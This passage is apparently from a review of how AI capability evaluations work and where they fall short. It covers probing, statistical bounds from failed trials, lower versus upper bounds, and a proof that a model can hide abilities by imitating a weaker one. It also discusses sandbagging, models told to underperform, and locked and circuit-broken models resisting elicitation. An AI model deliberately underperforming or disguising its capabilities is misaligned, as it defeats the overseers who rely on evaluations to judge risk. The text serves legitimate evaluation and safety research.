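Researchers can also design a control for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead it to the right answer. Early states led to the right answer more often, so a probe could score well by recognising a state's position in the reasoning. The control shuffled the labels among states from the same position, so position couldn't help a probe tell those states apart. All 50 probes in the main results did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

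Even a highly selective probe can't show that the model uses the information. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) probed four chatbots for three properties of a user's request: whether it needed outside information, whether it needed processing such as arithmetic, and whether it would change something in the world. Asking for Cristiano Ronaldo's current club needs only outside information, while finding this month's largest bill and paying it involves all three. The probes read the activations before the models had written anything.

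Across 920 requests, the probes got all three properties right 92.5 to 94.8 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. When researchers prompted the models directly, explaining the categories and giving four examples, the models' answers were right only 54 to 69 percent of the time. Choo and colleagues conclude that the activations contain the information but the models' answers don't reliably reflect it.

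That gap overstates the models' hidden capability, because the probes learned from 1,600 labelled requests and the models saw only four. Classifiers trained on only the text of the same 1,600 requests scored 83 to 86 percent, also well above the models' own answers, so much of the gap may come from having more examples of the categories. The better comparison is between the probes and these text classifiers. The probes scored about 7 to 9 points higher on the main test, and about 20 points or more higher on requests worded to mislead. One of these requests asked how many cables a report titled "Current Stock" listed, although the request itself gave the number.

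Choo and colleagues did not test whether the models use this information to choose or operate tools. They say such a test would require changing the activations and observing what the models do. The Othello experiments did this, and the model's moves changed to suit the altered board. Without such a test, a probe may detect information that has no effect on the model's behavior. For example, an early version of OLMo could only guess which sentence researchers had disturbed, although a probe identified it almost every time. A model can't use such information until further training teaches it how.

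### No successes in a hundred trials

If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each of 100 independent trials, the chance that it fails all of them is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5 percent when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

A model with a success rate above 3 percent has at least a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 trials. If a model fails all 100, its success rate is at most 3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. For *n* trials without a success, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 failures in a row.

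The bound is looser than it may sound, because a model with a true success rate of 3 percent would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in the next hundred attempts. The bound also assumes that the trials are independent, so ten attempts at each of ten problems provide less evidence about a model's ability in a subject than one attempt at each of a hundred problems.

Above all, the bound applies only to that test and that elicitation method. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of the buffer overflows it was given, a common type of software flaw. Repeating that test thousands of times would only have measured the 5 percent more precisely. When other researchers gave the same model better *scaffolding* (the software and instructions around it),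 it exploited 71 percent on a single attempt and all of them with several.

### Lower and upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. If a model fails a task, a better prompt, more training or new tools might have helped, and there is no principled way to tell whether anyone has found the best way to elicit a capability. The model may also be fairly good at parts of the task, and might learn the missing parts from material in its prompt.

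Lower bounds have limits too. A score of 60 percent on a set of security questions predicts a similar score on more questions of the same kind, but real attacks aren't drawn from a question set. Barnett and Thiergart think a model may do much better outside the test.

Some researchers are more hopeful about setting upper bounds on a model's capabilities if evaluators can change the model. Le and colleagues cite an argument by Zora Che and colleagues (2025) that editing a model's weights or activations gives a more cautious estimate, closer to the most the model could do. Such edits can achieve more than any prompt could. But the circuit-broken model resisted both fine-tuning and changes to its activations, so even this estimate can be too low.

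### A proof about distinctions

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a mathematical reason why a model's behaviour can't set an upper bound on its capabilities. The argument uses a *partition* of the model's inputs, which is a division into groups, where the model can't tell apart inputs in the same group.

Suppose the inputs are worked solutions, each with valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. A judge that reads only the final answers sends a model a solution and accepts any solution with the same final answer as a reply.

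A model that misreads 8 as 3 can't hide this from a judge that tries a valid solution ending in 3 and a valid one ending in 8. The model has to give the same reply to both, and that reply can't match both, so the judge will see a failure.

A model that can tell valid reasoning from flawed reasoning can easily hide that ability. It can answer every solution with a valid one that has the same final answer, just as a model that reads only final answers might. The judge then gets identical replies from both models. A sharper judge that also reads the reasoning would reveal the first model's ability if that model cooperates. If it keeps sending valid solutions, it fails on exactly the same inputs as the other model, and the judge still can't tell them apart.

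The general proof follows the same pattern. A model that draws a distinction can always ignore it and behave exactly like a model that lacks it, but the second model can't behave as if it had the distinction. Behaviour can therefore prove that a distinction is present, but it can prove that one is absent only if we assume the model cooperates, meaning that it passes whenever it can. Asking harder questions doesn't remove the need for this assumption.

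The proof depends on several other assumptions:

- A model's reply depends only on the current input, with any random choice counted as part of that input. The model remembers nothing from one test to the next.
- Two inputs are either exactly the same to the model or different, with nothing in between.
- The model can give any pattern of replies that its distinctions allow. The proof shows that a perfect disguise exists, but not that a real model could work it out or would want to use it.
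- The model stays the same throughout, so fine-tuning and changes to its weights fall outside the result.

Mahran also stresses that a system can tell inputs apart without being able to do a task. For example, a program that copies its input distinguishes between all inputs, but it may be able to do nothing else.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* is a single-author preprint from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it. Its central argument is short and easy to verify, but people are more likely to doubt how well its assumptions fit real models. Imitating a weaker model perfectly seems very difficult, and an imperfect imitation may leave traces. But a model can also perform below its ability without trying to hide anything. A base model writes what is likely to come next, so if a prompt reads like a weak student's homework, the model may give a weak student's answer.

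Changing a model can sometimes reveal capabilities that its behaviour hides. Mahran describes experiments by Cameron Tice and colleagues (2025), who added random noise to the weights of models they had told to underperform. Noise normally makes a model worse, but these models improved significantly in all 17 combinations of model and test. The method isn't reliable for every kind of hiding. Noise recovered at most 3 percent when Le and colleagues tried it on their eleven locked models.

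Similar reasoning applies to probes. If a probe gives different readings for two internal states, the states must differ, but identical readings don't show that the states are the same, because the probe may miss a difference. Mahran concludes that a probe can establish absence only if it preserves all the information in what it reads.

### What can support a claim of absence

Knowing how a model was trained can give stronger evidence that it lacks a capability. If no training document states an arbitrary fact, such as the year of an obscure event, a model trained only on those documents can hardly have learned it. This is why the models trained without documents on dangerous biology were informative. The argument is weaker for skills, which a model may learn from indirect evidence. Some of the small models trained without the sentences bearing on a disputed grammatical rule still learned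 something about the rule.

If a model still fails after strong fine-tuning, that is also evidence that it lacks the ability, and the evidence is stronger if the same procedure reliably recovers known hidden abilities. An evaluator could lock a copy of the model, run the procedure on it, and measure how much of the locked ability returns. If the procedure recovers nearly everything from the locked copy and nothing from the original, the original probably lacks the ability or hides it in a way that the lock didn't imitate. The circuit-broken model is a reason to take the second possibility seriously. Fine-tuning also requires suitable examples, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can supply these for an ability that humans lack, such as finding a kind of security flaw that no one has discovered.

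If fine-tuning succeeds but takes as many examples as it does for a similar, unexposed model, the model probably lacked the ability beforehand. A hidden ability could go undetected in this comparison only if it also didn't speed up learning.

Each kind of evidence can mislead, but their weaknesses differ, so a claim supported by all of them is much stronger than one supported only by failed tests. Researchers can collect every kind for a BabyLM model because they have its full training text and can afford to train a second model without part of it. For a large commercial model, outsiders usually can't search the training data, and training a comparison model would cost too much.

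In 2026, evaluators still rely heavily on tests that models fail. Le and colleagues write that the case for releasing a leading model increasingly rests on tests showing that it can't do something dangerous. Researchers still treat fine-tuning as the standard for checking such results, and both Le and colleagues and *Activation Flow* compare their methods with it. Mahran argues that inferring from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability requires assuming that the model was cooperating. Barnett and Thiergart hold that an argument for a system's safety should state and justify the assumptions behind its tests.

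To assess the risk of misuse by people, evaluators may not need to find everything a model could do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that it is enough to bring out more than an attacker could. Evaluators may have an advantage over attackers, such as a version of the model without safety training or permission to fine-tune it. That advantage largely disappears if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. It also offers little reassurance about a model that acts on its own, which might use abilities that no evaluator had elicited.
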